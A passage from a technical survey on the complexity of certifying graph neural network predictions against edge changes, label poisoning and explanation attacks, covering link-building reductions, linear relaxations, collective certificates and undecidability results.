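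Pages 6 and 7 do worse because they are neighbours. Most of page 7's visitors come from page 6, and once page 6 sends half of them to page 1 instead, page 7 has fewer to send. In the best solution, the pages that link to page 1, including page 2, which already did, form an independent set, meaning that no two of them share an edge.

### The reduction from independent set

Deciding whether a graph has an independent set of size $k$ is NP-complete even if every node has exactly three neighbours. Olsen reduces this problem to link building for regular graphs, in which every node has the same number $d$ of neighbours. The reduction turns such a graph $H$ into a web graph:

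1. Every node of $H$ becomes a page, and every edge becomes a pair of links, one in each direction.
2. Two extra pages, $r$ and $s$, have $y$ parallel links to each other in each direction. Every page from $H$ gets $x - d$ parallel links to $s$, so it has $x$ outgoing links in total.
3. The page $p$, whose PageRank the owner wants to raise, and a partner $q$ link to each other and to nothing else.

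All pages from $H$ start with the same PageRank and the same number of outgoing links, so each is equally attractive on its own. Adding links from the other pages doesn't help, because $q$'s only link already goes to $p$, and a new link from $r$ or $s$ would share that page's PageRank with $y$ existing links, where $y$ is very large.

The choice therefore depends only on how the selected pages affect each other. Let $\pi$ be their common PageRank. When page $u$ adds a link to $p$, each of its existing links carries a share of $1/(x+1)$ instead of $1/x$. Each neighbour of $u$ loses about

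$$\alpha\pi\left(\frac1x - \frac1{x+1}\right) = \frac{\alpha\pi}{x(x+1)}.$$

This matters to $p$ only if the neighbour also links to $p$, so every edge between two selected pages slightly lowers $p$'s PageRank. Pages that are not neighbours can also affect each other, but only through other pages. Each intermediate page passes on only $\alpha/x$ of its visits along each link, and at most $d$ paths of length two connect any two pages, so the loss is smaller by a factor of at least about $x/(\alpha d)$. If $x$ is large enough, these indirect losses together are smaller than the loss from a single edge. Then, whenever $H$ has an independent set of size $k$, the best $k$ links come from pages that form such a set.

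Olsen uses $x = 2d^2k^3/(1-\alpha^2)$. For a ring of six nodes and $k = 3$, this gives each page about 780 outgoing links, only two of which go to its neighbours. $y$ has to be over 100,000. These numbers grow only polynomially, so the reduction is fast, but the web graph it builds does not resemble a real one.

Link building is NP-hard. It is also W[1]-hard in $k$, because the reduction from independent set in regular graphs keeps $k$ the same and that problem is W[1]-hard.

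The third result is that link building has no fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would get within a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$. Olsen shows that an independent set beats any other choice by at least a constant times $n^{-1}d^{-6}k^{-9}$, where $n$ is the number of pages. This gap is small, but for $\varepsilon$ of this size $1/\varepsilon$ is still polynomial in the input size, so a scheme could determine in polynomial time whether an independent set of the required size exists.

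### Why a constant-factor approximation does not help

*An Approximation Algorithm for the Link Building Problem* (Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose result is within a constant factor of the optimum. It adds one link at a time, always choosing the one that most increases the chance that a walker who starts at a random page reaches $p$ before restarting. A link's effect on this chance never grows as others are added, and for such objectives greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the optimum.

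PageRank also depends on how often the walker comes back to $p$ after reaching it. This effect can grow as links are added, for instance if a page that $p$ links to, and that has no links of its own, links back and closes a short cycle. Olsen and colleagues therefore leave returns out of the greedy choice and bound them separately. The expected number of visits per arrival lies between 1 and $1/(1-\alpha^2)$, so the guarantee becomes

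$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(p) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha^2)\left(1 - \frac1e\right)\pi_{\text{best}}(p).$$

For $\alpha = 0.85$, the best possible PageRank is at most 5.7 times what the greedy method achieves. If new links cannot increase the returns, this factor drops to 1.58. A simpler method ranks pages by their original PageRank divided by one more than their number of links. It has no comparable guarantee, and Olsen and colleagues construct graphs on which the best possible PageRank is about 13.8 times what this method achieves.

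This guarantee is consistent with the hardness result. In the reduction, the best PageRank is almost the same whether or not the graph has a large enough independent set, so an algorithm that may be off by a factor of 5.7 cannot distinguish the two cases.

In the ring, the greedy algorithm first picks page 5. Whichever page it adds next, page 1's PageRank is then 0.3719, less than 1% below the optimum of 0.3745. If a label flips when page 1's PageRank exceeds 0.373, the greedy attack fails even though a successful attack exists. Page 1 cannot get more returns in this graph, so the guarantee limits the optimum to 0.59. This bound would certify the label only if the threshold were above 0.59.

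Approximating the margin instead of the PageRank is no easier. An algorithm that always came within some fixed factor of the worst-case margin would also get its sign right, and so would decide robustness. *Target PageRank* (2026) proves that a related problem, deciding whether adding exactly $B$ edges can give chosen nodes prescribed PageRank scores, is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest achievable distance from those scores within a constant factor, because it would have to return zero whenever an exact match exists and would therefore solve the NP-complete problem.

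### From random restarts to a single target

Bojchevski and Günnemann use link building to show that optimising PageRank under a global budget is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. Their proof is for a general problem that allows any restart distribution, and it uses uniform restarts. In the robustness certificate, the walker always restarts at the target. This special case could be easier than the general problem, so the proof doesn't show that certification is hard.

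The following derivation, which is original, closes this gap. Take a link-building graph with $n$ pages, each with at least one outgoing link. Add a target $t$ with a fixed link to every page and no incoming links. A walker who restarts at $t$ either restarts again or moves to a uniformly random page, and from there behaves like the walker in link building until the next restart. Let $Z_{uv}$ be the expected number of visits to $v$, before the next restart, by a walker who starts at $u$. Then

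$$\pi_t(v) = (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_u Z_{uv} = \alpha\,\pi(v)$$

for every page $v$, where $\pi(v)$ is the PageRank with uniform restarts. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, belongs to $t$ itself.

The margin can now be made to depend on $p$ alone. Let the node scores be $h_p = c - 1$ and $h_u = c$ for every other node, including $t$. Since the personalised PageRank values add up to 1,

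$$m_t = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\,h_u = c - \pi_t(p) = c - \alpha\,\pi(p).$$

The label of $t$ flips exactly when the attacker can push the PageRank of $p$ above $c/\alpha$. For the ring, with page 1 as $p$ and $c = 0.317$, the margins are:

| New links to page 1 | PageRank of page 1 | Margin of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2720 | 0.0858 |
| from 6 and 7 (most popular) | 0.3668 | 0.0052 |
| from 5 and any other (greedy) | 0.3719 | 0.0009 |
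| from 4 and 6 (best) | 0.3745 | **−0.0013** |

For the graphs in Olsen's reduction, $c/\alpha$ must lie between the PageRank that every independent set of size $k$ achieves and the highest PageRank that any other choice achieves. The proof gives explicit bounds, so such a value is easy to compute.

The reduction also has to be adjusted because it uses parallel links, while an edge in π-PPNP is either present or absent. Olsen gives a variant without parallel links for the case in which some pages are unavailable. It replaces $r$ and $s$ with a group of $x-d$ pages that all link to one another, and every page from $H$ links to every page in the group. In a certification problem, the group's pages are unavailable to the attacker in the sense that their links to $p$ are not fragile.

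Certifying a single π-PPNP label under a global budget is therefore coNP-complete, since one can check a proposed attack by solving a linear system. Finding an attack is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the budget. Both results hold even if the attacker can only add links to one node, at most one from each source. The gap in Olsen's proof is only polynomially small, so $c$ needs few digits and the hardness does not depend on huge numbers.

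Without the global budget, these instances are trivial. The attacker would add every available link to $p$, and policy iteration would find this attack.

### A linear relaxation

For the combined budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann compute a lower bound on the worst-case margin. They first put an auxiliary node that works like the switches of Csáji and colleagues on every fragile edge. When the walker returns from an edge that is off, a reward of the opposite sign cancels the score for the extra visit. The resulting linear program has at most $2|V| + 3|F|$ variables and constraints, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $F$ the set of fragile edges.

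The main variable, $x_i$, measures how often the walker is at node $i$, including returns from edges that are off. If $d_i$ is the number of fixed and fragile edges at $i$, each of them receives $x_i/d_i$. All edges at one node therefore carry the same amount, and the program can count the changes there by adding up the traffic through changed edges:

$$\sum_j y_{ij} \le b_i\,\frac{x_i}{d_i}.$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the traffic through the fragile edge from $i$ to $j$ in its changed state, and $b_i$ is the local budget. This constraint is linear.

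The same trick does not work for the whole graph, because an edge at a busy node carries more traffic than one at a quiet node. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore add a counter for each state of each fragile edge and require certain products of counters and traffic to be zero. The resulting quadratically constrained program is exact, but it is not convex and is hard to solve. (A semidefinite relaxation would not help, since its constraints are always satisfiable.)

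The relaxation they use replaces the counters and products with a single linear constraint,

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in F} \frac{d_i}{\bar x_i}\,y_{ij} \le B,$$

where $\bar x_i$ is an upper bound on $x_i$ and $B$ is the global budget. A complete change at node $i$ now costs $x_i/\bar x_i$ instead of 1. Since this is never more than 1, every real attack within the budget still fits, and a positive minimum proves robustness. But the attacker gets a discount at every node with less traffic than its upper bound, and may also change an edge partially.

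In the four-account example, this is enough to lose the certificate. With a global budget of one, A's worst-case margin is 0.25, but an original calculation with the tightest possible upper bounds gives a relaxed minimum of 0, so the method cannot decide the case. In this solution, A half-follows C and half-follows D, and D drops B completely. Each half-change at A uses only ¼ of the budget because A has half of its maximum traffic, and the change at D uses ½ for the same reason. The attacker therefore makes the equivalent of two changes within a budget of one.

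Bojchevski and Günnemann appear to compute the upper bounds in their main text incorrectly. They run policy iteration once for each node $i$, with a score of 1 at that node and 0 elsewhere. This maximises the PageRank of $i$, but by their formula, $x_i$ is the PageRank multiplied by $d_i/(d_i - k_i)$, where $k_i$ is the number of edges at $i$ that are off. For A, the highest PageRank is 0.5 and the highest $x_A$ is 1.5. With the uncorrected bounds of 0.5 for A and ⅛ for D, the linear program returns a lower bound of 1 on the margin, although A can reach a margin of 0.25 by following C.

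Multiplying each result by the factor's largest possible value fixes the method. The paper's appendix also gives a cruder bound that is faster to compute and already includes the factor.

A negative minimum does not prove that a label can change. Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest applying the changes in the relaxed solution and checking whether the prediction flips. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* has a version with unequal edge costs that also covers global budgets.

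In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments, the attacker could only delete edges, and the local budgets were the same as in their tests without a global budget. Adding a global budget clearly increased the share of nodes they could certify. On Citeseer, it made a larger difference at the higher local attack strength, $s = 10$. This is plausible, since small local budgets already limit the total number of changes that matter. They plot the shares as curves without stating percentages. If they used the uncorrected upper bounds, some certificates could be invalid and the shares too high.

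Certificates for global budgets also take more computation than those for local budgets. On random graphs, the running time grew linearly with the number of edges. But each target node requires a separate linear program for every rival class, whereas a few runs cover all nodes under local budgets. This is presumably why the global-budget results cover only 150 randomly chosen test nodes, while the local-budget results cover the whole test set.

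## Many nodes at once, poisoned training labels and explanations

If we add up separate certificates for many accounts, we allow the attacker to use a different graph against each one. A real attacker has to choose one graph for all of them, so more labels may stay unchanged than this total. Computing how many can be hard even when each label is easy to certify on its own.

### One attack, three targets

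Suppose accounts U, V and W all have the label "real", and a network changes an account's label to "fake" if the account follows at least one account with a spam flag. U follows accounts 1 and 2, V follows 2 and 3, and W follows 3 and 4. No account has a flag at first, and the attacker can add one.

| Account flagged | U | V | W | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fake | real | real | 2 |
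| 2 | fake | fake | real | 1 |
| 3 | real | fake | fake | 1 |
| 4 | real | real | fake | 2 |

The attacker can change any of the three labels, so separate certificates find no robust label. But no single attack changes all three. If $\ell_n(G)$ is the label of target $n$ in graph $G$, then

$$\sum_n \min_{G'} \mathbf 1[\ell_n(G') = \ell_n(G)] \ \le\ \min_{G'} \sum_n \mathbf 1[\ell_n(G') = \ell_n(G)],$$

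where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left side is 0 here and the right side is 1.

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, compute a lower bound on the right side from certificates for single nodes. For feature changes, the method needs two things for each target $n$. One is the smallest number of changes, $p_n$, at which the single-node certificate fails. The other is the receptive field $R_n$, the set of nodes whose features can influence the target's label. The attacker then distributes a budget of $r$ changes over the graph:

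$$\max \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in R_n} b_j \ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_j b_j \le r.$$

Here $b_j$ is the number of changes at node $j$, and $t_n$ can be 1 only if enough changes fall within the receptive field of $n$. The number of targets minus this maximum is the number of labels guaranteed to remain unchanged simultaneously. In the example, $r$ and all the $p_n$ are 1, the maximum is 2, and at least one label is guaranteed to remain unchanged.

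In their experiments, Schuchardt and colleagues let $b_j$ and $t_n$ take fractional values, which turns the integer program into a linear one. If V changed its label only after following two flagged accounts, the integer program would guarantee that at least two labels survive, and the linear program would give a lower bound of 1.5. Since the number of surviving labels must be whole, that bound rounds up to two.

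The method counts changes regardless of what they do. Suppose U and V follow the same account, and one word in its profile would flip U while a different word would flip V. A single change cannot do both, but the program lets one change flip both nodes. The method is also no better than separate certificates if the network has two layers and the attacker can add any edge to the graph, because any node could then end up in any receptive field.

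For deletions of binary features on Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certifiable radius from 7.18 to 351.73. This radius is the average budget for the whole graph, with each budget weighted by the share of labels certified at that budget. A long tail of budgets at which few labels remain certified therefore raises it a lot. On Cora-ML, with feature and edge deletions combined, the largest number of feature deletions at which at least half the labels were certified rose from 6 to 39, a measure that depends less on the tail.

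### Hard together, easy apart

Schuchardt and colleagues call the exact joint problem "usually not tractable", but they only encode their bound as a mixed-integer program and give no reduction. An original reduction from hitting set shows that the joint problem is hard. The three-node example is a hitting-set instance with the sets {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. In general, each element becomes an account without a flag, and each set becomes a target that follows the accounts of its elements. One message-passing layer gives each target the scores $(\tfrac12, s)$, where $s$ is the number of flagged accounts it follows.

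Certifying one target is trivial, because a single flag changes its label. But some attack with $k$ flags changes every label if and only if there is a hitting set of size at most $k$. Deciding whether every such attack leaves at least one label unchanged is therefore coNP-complete, and finding an attack that changes them all is W[2]-hard in the number of flags. Both results hold for a fixed network without a ReLU. When every $p_n$ equals 1, the integer program of Schuchardt and colleagues also solves hitting set, so their bound is NP-hard to compute exactly.

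The PageRank-based model π-PPNP is an exception when only local budgets limit the attacker. Bojchevski and Günnemann point out that, for each pair of classes, policy iteration finds one graph that is worst for all nodes at once. With two classes, the separate certificates for all nodes that share a predicted label therefore give the exact joint count for those nodes.

### When a fraction of robust labels is enough

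A platform may be satisfied if 90% of its important accounts have robust labels. *Robo GNN* (Guan, Ma and Wu, 2022) defines a PageRank-based classifier as $(p, \theta)$-robust if at least a fraction $\theta$ of the target nodes are robust to any change of up to $p$ links from a given vulnerable set. Each of these nodes must keep a positive worst-case margin for its true label, so the definition uses the separate count. For U, V and W, the fraction at $p = 1$ would be 0, although every attack leaves at least a third of the labels unchanged.

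Guan and colleagues claim that checking this property is NP-hard, and sketch a reduction from link building for the special case where $\theta = 1$ and $p$ equals the number of vulnerable links. But there the attacker can change every vulnerable link, so the global budget has no effect, and policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time. The reduction therefore cannot work as written unless P = NP.

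The claim is essentially right for smaller $p$. With $\theta = 1$ and a single target, the problem is to certify one π-PPNP label under a global budget, which is coNP-complete by the adapted link-building reduction. With more targets the problem stays in coNP, because a list with one attack for each vulnerable target is still a short proof that too few are robust.

The same issue affects their algorithm, which uses policy iteration to search for the worst attack with at most $p$ links. Policy iteration does not guarantee an optimum under a global budget, so the algorithm can miss the worst attack and count too many nodes as robust.

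Guan and colleagues also look for the smallest set of links to protect so that the classifier becomes $(p, \theta)$-robust. They point out that this is at least as hard as checking robustness, since the smallest set is empty exactly when the classifier is already robust. They use a greedy heuristic that protects links near the targets that seem easiest to make robust.

### Poisoned labels and retraining

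Label poisoning is a two-level problem, because every choice of flipped labels requires retraining the network. No simple formula describes the result of training an ordinary neural network. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid this difficulty by certifying very wide networks.

As a network gets wider, training has to move each weight less, and the network behaves more and more like a linear function of its weights. The effect of training then depends on the neural tangent kernel,

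$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb E_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(i),\ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(j)\rangle\big],$$

where $f_\theta(i)$ is the output for node $i$ and the average is over random initial weights. The kernel value is large if changing the weights to raise one node's output also raises the other's. The features and edges affect $Q$, but the labels do not, so a label attack leaves it unchanged. Poisoned features change the kernel itself, and the certificate in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* for that attack is not exact.

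With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, with kernel $Q$. For $m$ training nodes with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, training solves

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha_i \le C}\ \frac12 \sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i \alpha_j Q_{ij} - \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

and the sign of $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$ is the predicted label of node $t$. Training thus gives each labelled node an influence $\alpha_i$, which the constant $C$ limits.

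The next example uses invented numbers. It has two training nodes, with $Q_{11} = Q_{22} = 1$ and $Q_{12} = 0.5$. The test node has kernel values of 0.2 with node 1 and 0.8 with node 2.

| Labels of nodes 1 and 2 | Influence of each, $C = 3$ | Score of test node | Influence of each, $C = 0.5$ | Score of test node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −, + | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
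| +, − | 2 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| −, − | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With $C = 3$, flipping node 1's label raises the score, although node 1 had supported the positive prediction. The two similar nodes now have different labels, and training gives both more influence in order to separate them. Sorting the labels by their original influence would not reveal this effect.

### From two levels to one program

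The SVM's training problem is convex, so a set of conditions known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions describes its solutions exactly. Let $g_i = y_i \sum_j y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij}$, the amount by which the trained classifier favours node $i$'s label. Each training node must then satisfy one of these conditions:

- $\alpha_i = 0$ and $g_i \ge 1$;
- $0 < \alpha_i < C$ and $g_i = 1$;
- $\alpha_i = C$ and $g_i \le 1$.

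Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints. The program then searches over labels and training results together, without a separate training step. Two binary variables per training node select the condition, and a third sets the label. Products such as $z_i = y_i \alpha_i$ also become linear, because $y_i$ has only two possible values. For instance, the inequalities

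$$-\alpha_i \le z_i \le \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - C(1 - y_i) \le z_i \le C(1 + y_i) - \alpha_i$$

force $z_i = \alpha_i$ if $y_i = 1$ and $z_i = -\alpha_i$ if $y_i = -1$. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with $3m$ binary variables. A positive minimum proves that no allowed set of flips changes the test node's label. A collective version adds one binary variable per test node and finds the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips can change.

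This conversion involves no relaxation, so the certificate is exact for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the output differs from the SVM's by order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with probability approaching 1 as $w$ grows. A certificate can therefore fail for a particular finite network if the worst-case margin is small.

### Is certifying poisoned labels hard?

Sabanayagam and colleagues describe the computation as NP-hard because solving mixed-integer programs is NP-hard. Writing the computation as such a program only shows that it is no harder than integer programming. They also cite the hardness of certifying a fixed network against changed inputs, but that result does not carry over to label flips.

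One special case turns out to be easy. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, show that if

$$\max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le \frac1C,$$

then $\alpha_i = C$ for every training node, whatever the labels. Under this condition, increasing any $\alpha_i$ never makes the training objective worse, so all of them can go up to the limit. The column for $C = 0.5$ in the example shows this case. The prediction is then a vote in which each label has a fixed weight, and flipping the labels with the largest contributions first gives the smallest attack. The mixed-integer program describes this case too, even though sorting solves it.

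Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that, with more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that produce one chosen class is NP-hard. A robustness certificate requires only the fewest flips that produce any wrong class, which they compute in polynomial time. The prediction changes if any one rival class overtakes the current winner, so the algorithm can compare the winner with each rival separately.

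This makes exact certificates possible for much larger training sets. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark with 50,000 training images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels. They did not test graph neural networks. A small $C$ can reduce accuracy, although they report that accuracy stayed competitive.

Certifying many predictions jointly is hard even when training gives every node the same influence. The following derivation is original and again uses hitting set. Each element is a training node with label +1, and there is one extra training node with label −1. The kernel value is 1 between each training node and itself and 0 between different training nodes, so all training nodes always have the same influence. For each set $S$, there is a test node whose kernel value is 1 with the elements of $S$, 0 with the other elements and $|S| - 1$ with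 the extra node.

Each test node's score starts at a positive multiple of $|S| - (|S| - 1) = 1$. Flipping the label of any element of $S$ makes the score negative, while flipping the extra node's label only raises it. A set of $k$ flips therefore changes every prediction exactly when the flipped elements form a hitting set. For SVMs with arbitrary kernels, which the certificate also covers, finding such an attack is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard in the number of flips. Whether certifying a single prediction is hard for larger $C$ appears to be open.

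### How many labels an attacker needs

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the certificates on several small graphs. One contained the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled nodes per class, so a budget of 5% of the labels allows one flip. When each test node was certified separately against one flip, 79.1% of the nodes were correctly classified and provably robust for APPNP, a PageRank-based network, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE, a message-passing network. An ordinary neural network that doesn't use the graph reached only 22.7%. With four flips, the attacker could change any single prediction of any of the graph neural networks.

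The collective certificates, computed on 50 random test nodes in each of five runs, were much stronger. The table gives the average share of predictions that survived the worst single attack.

| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| SGC (GCN without ReLU) | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary neural network | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

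With four flips, more than 40% of the predictions survived for the graph neural networks in the comparison. A fifth flip made almost no difference. The GCN's share stayed the same, and those of SGC and APPNP each fell by 0.8 percentage points, or two out of 250 predictions. Similar plateaus appeared on other datasets, though not for every network.

Sabanayagam and colleagues leave the cause of the plateau open. A few label flips may be enough to push nearly all test nodes into one class. Nodes already predicted to be in that class would keep their prediction, and changing them would require a push in the opposite direction. This would explain why the attacker can change any prediction separately but only about half of them together. It also fits the finding that denser graphs can produce a plateau, because the predictions for nodes with many shared neighbours are likely to shift in the same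 direction.

The number of labels limits the method, which the paper runs on graphs up to the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer. The paper describes exhaustive enumeration as infeasible beyond one or two flips, but this seems too pessimistic for the smallest cases. There are only 60,460 ways to flip up to six of 20 binary labels. Once the kernel is known, each retraining means solving a convex problem with 20 variables, so a computer could try them all. With 70 labels and seven classes, enumeration soon becomes impractical as the number of flips grows.

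### Explanations that survive changes

A chemist who wants to know why a network considers a molecule mutagenic may look for a substructure that explains the label. The explanation is more useful if it also holds for molecules that differ by one or two bonds. Qiu and colleagues formalise this idea with the robust counterfactual witness. For a node $v$ with label $\ell$ in graph $G$, a subgraph $W$ is

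- a factual witness if $v$ has label $\ell$ in $W$ alone;
- a counterfactual witness if, in addition, $v$ has a different label in $G \setminus W$, the graph without the edges of $W$;
- a $k$-robust counterfactual witness if it remains a counterfactual witness for label $\ell$ after any change of up to $k$ node pairs outside $W$.

In the reputation network from the introduction, account C has a reputation of 2 and is friends with A (−3) and B (5). Its total is 4, so the network labels it "real". The link B–C is a factual witness, because C's total with B alone is 7. It is also a counterfactual witness, because without this link the total is −1.

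| Change outside the witness | C's total | C's total without B–C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 (real) | −1 (fake) |
| add C–D | 1 (real) | −4 (fake) |
| delete A–C | 7 (real) | **2 (real)** |

None of these changes alters C's label. But once A–C is removed, C would be labelled real even without B, so the link B–C no longer explains the label. The witness is therefore not 1-robust, even though the label is robust to any single change outside the witness.

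### Checking a witness

For $k = 0$, checking a witness takes polynomial time, since it only requires running the network on $G$, $W$ and $G \setminus W$. For general $k$, Qiu and colleagues claim NP-hardness and, for PageRank-based networks, sketch a reduction from link building. In link building, all new links point to one page, but here the attacker may change any pair outside the witness. The sketch is incomplete because it doesn't show that the other changes are harmless.

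A new reduction from hitting set closes this gap for message-passing networks. It starts from the directed graph used for edge attacks, where adding an edge from the source to an element means choosing that element. The witness consists of all the initial edges. Node $v$ has class 2 in the witness alone and class 1 when the witness is removed, so the witness is both factual and counterfactual.

To make other new edges harmless, the construction replaces each set node with $2k+2$ copies and raises $v$'s threshold from $\tfrac12$ to $k+\tfrac12$. Without the witness, $k$ new edges into $v$ add at most $k$ to its score for class 2, so $v$ stays in class 1. With the witness, if the attacker chooses no element of some set, each new edge can switch off at most one copy of that set. At least $k+2$ copies then remain active, so $v$ stays in class 2. The witness is therefore $k$-robust exactly when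 no $k$ elements hit every set.

Checking a witness is coNP-complete for one fixed three-layer network with sum aggregation. The problem is in coNP because one successful change is a short proof that the witness is not robust.

### Finding a witness

Finding a robust witness also requires choosing which subgraph to use. The whole graph is always a trivial witness, because no pairs remain outside it to change, so the question is whether a smaller one exists. Qiu and colleagues claim that this problem is coNP-hard, but their proof sketch has two gaps.

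For the complementary problem, the sketch guesses one subgraph and one change that defeats it, but showing that no witness exists requires showing that every subgraph fails. The sketch also derives hardness from the hardness of checking a given witness, which isn't valid in general because a problem can have an obvious solution even if other candidates are hard to check.

The question is whether there is a subgraph that survives every allowed change. This places it in $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs checkable in polynomial time with an NP oracle (a hypothetical subroutine that solves NP problems in one step). Whether finding a witness is as hard as the hardest problems in that class appears to be open.

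### The PageRank case

For PageRank-based networks, Qiu and colleagues claim that checking a witness takes polynomial time if the attacker can change at most $k$ pairs in total and at most $b$ at each node. They use policy iteration to check whether the node's label can change in the full graph, but they do not check whether the witness stays counterfactual and instead infer this from the original graph.

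Another small original example shows that this inference fails. A node has its own score of 1 and follows X, with a score of 5, and Y, with a score of −4. X and Y follow no one. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ and a self-loop at every node, the node's margin is 0.8. Removing the link to X lowers the margin to −0.67, so that link is a counterfactual witness. No single change outside the witness makes the margin negative, so the witness passes the test for $k = b = 1$. But if the link to Y is removed first, removing the link to X leaves a margin of 1, so the witness is no longer counterfactual.

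For two classes, the test can be fixed by running policy iteration a second time, on the graph without the witness and with the signs of the scores reversed. If the only limit is a local budget on each node's outgoing links, both runs are exact, so a witness can be checked in polynomial time.

A total limit of $k$ changes removes this guarantee. Qiu and colleagues run policy iteration with only the local budget and reject the witness if the resulting attack uses more than $k$ changes, though they acknowledge that this can reject valid witnesses. An exact polynomial-time test for such limits is unlikely to exist in general, because certifying a π-PPNP label under a global budget is coNP-complete even if each node can change only one outgoing link.

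## Safety over all possible graphs: the undecidable cases

Every check so far starts from one graph and a limited set of changes to it. A safety rule can instead cover every graph the network might receive. Sälzer (2026), in *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard*, gives the example of a network that must never accept a red node with more than three blue neighbours. For several standard kinds of GNN, no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a rule holds.

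### From a safety rule to satisfiability

A GNN is satisfiable if it accepts at least one node of at least one graph. To turn a rule into a satisfiability question, one builds a second network that accepts exactly the violations. Let $\mathrm{trunc}(x) = \max(0, \min(x, 1))$, an activation function known as truncated ReLU. Suppose that the original network gives each node an output $y$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the node if $y \ge \tfrac12$. Let $r$ be 1 for red nodes and 0 for all others, and let $B$ be the node's number of blue neighbours. The second network runs the original one and also computes

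$$q = \mathrm{trunc}(B - 3), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{trunc}(y + r + q - 2).$$

The value $q$ is 1 if the node has at least four blue neighbours and 0 otherwise. For a red node with at least four blue neighbours, the output is $y$, so the second network accepts the node exactly when the original does. For any other node the output is 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when the second network is unsatisfiable.

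Satisfiability is also no harder than checking rules in general, because "the network never accepts anything" is itself a rule.

Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, distinguish three kinds of question, with examples about a network that labels power plants as essential:

- Does every plant that serves over a thousand users get the label? A violation is such a plant that the network rejects.
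- Does every plant with the label have at least three substations? A violation is an accepted plant with fewer.
- Can a plant with the label be a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 MW? Here a satisfying graph is good news, because it shows that the network allows this case.

A rule for all graphs covers graphs of any size, so there are infinitely many to test. A program can still test all coloured graphs with one node, then all those with two, and so on. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but it will run forever if the rule holds.

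A problem can be decidable even when the search space is infinite. In the example, a fifth blue neighbour has no effect on $q$, so if nothing else in the network depended on $B$, a search could stop at four blue neighbours. If a program could use the weights to compute a limit on the size of the smallest violation, testing all graphs up to that size would decide whether the network is safe. When satisfiability is undecidable, no program can compute such a limit, so for any computable function of the network's size, some network's smallest violation is larger.

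### Writing a word puzzle as a graph

Sälzer and Lange prove that it is undecidable whether a given single-output graph classifier outputs 0 on at least one graph. Their networks use sum aggregation and a sum readout, with an ordinary feedforward ReLU network in each layer and after the readout. The graphs are undirected and can have any size, and the node features can be any real numbers.

The proof is a reduction from Post's correspondence problem. Each tile in the problem has an upper and a lower word, and the task is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same text above and below. In Sälzer and Lange's example, the tiles are (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), and the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 spells "aabbaaabb" in both rows. No algorithm solves this problem for every set of tiles, even when the words use only two letters.

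A solution becomes a graph with three chains of nodes. The first has one node for each letter of the upper text, and the second has one for each letter of the lower text. An edge connects the upper and lower nodes at each position. The third chain has one node for each tile in the sequence. Each tile node has edges to the first letters of its upper and lower words. For the sequence 1, 2, the second tile node has edges to position 2 in the upper chain and position 3 in the lower chain.

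The network has to reject every graph that does not have this form. To recognise a chain, it uses a position number in each node's features. The first node's number must be 1, and every middle node's number must be the average of its two neighbours' numbers in the chain. A separate ring of nodes that all have the same number would pass this test, so the readout also checks that the number of nodes in each chain equals the position number of its last node.

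All these checks use one small gadget,

$$\langle x \le m \rangle = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m - 1)\big),$$

which is 0 if $x \le m$, rises with $x$ and stays at 1 from $m + 1$ onwards. The sum $\langle x \le m \rangle + \langle -x \le -m \rangle$ is 0 only if $x = m$, so it tests equality. (The paper prints the second term as $\langle -x \le m \rangle$, which would accept $x = 0$ when $m = 1$.)

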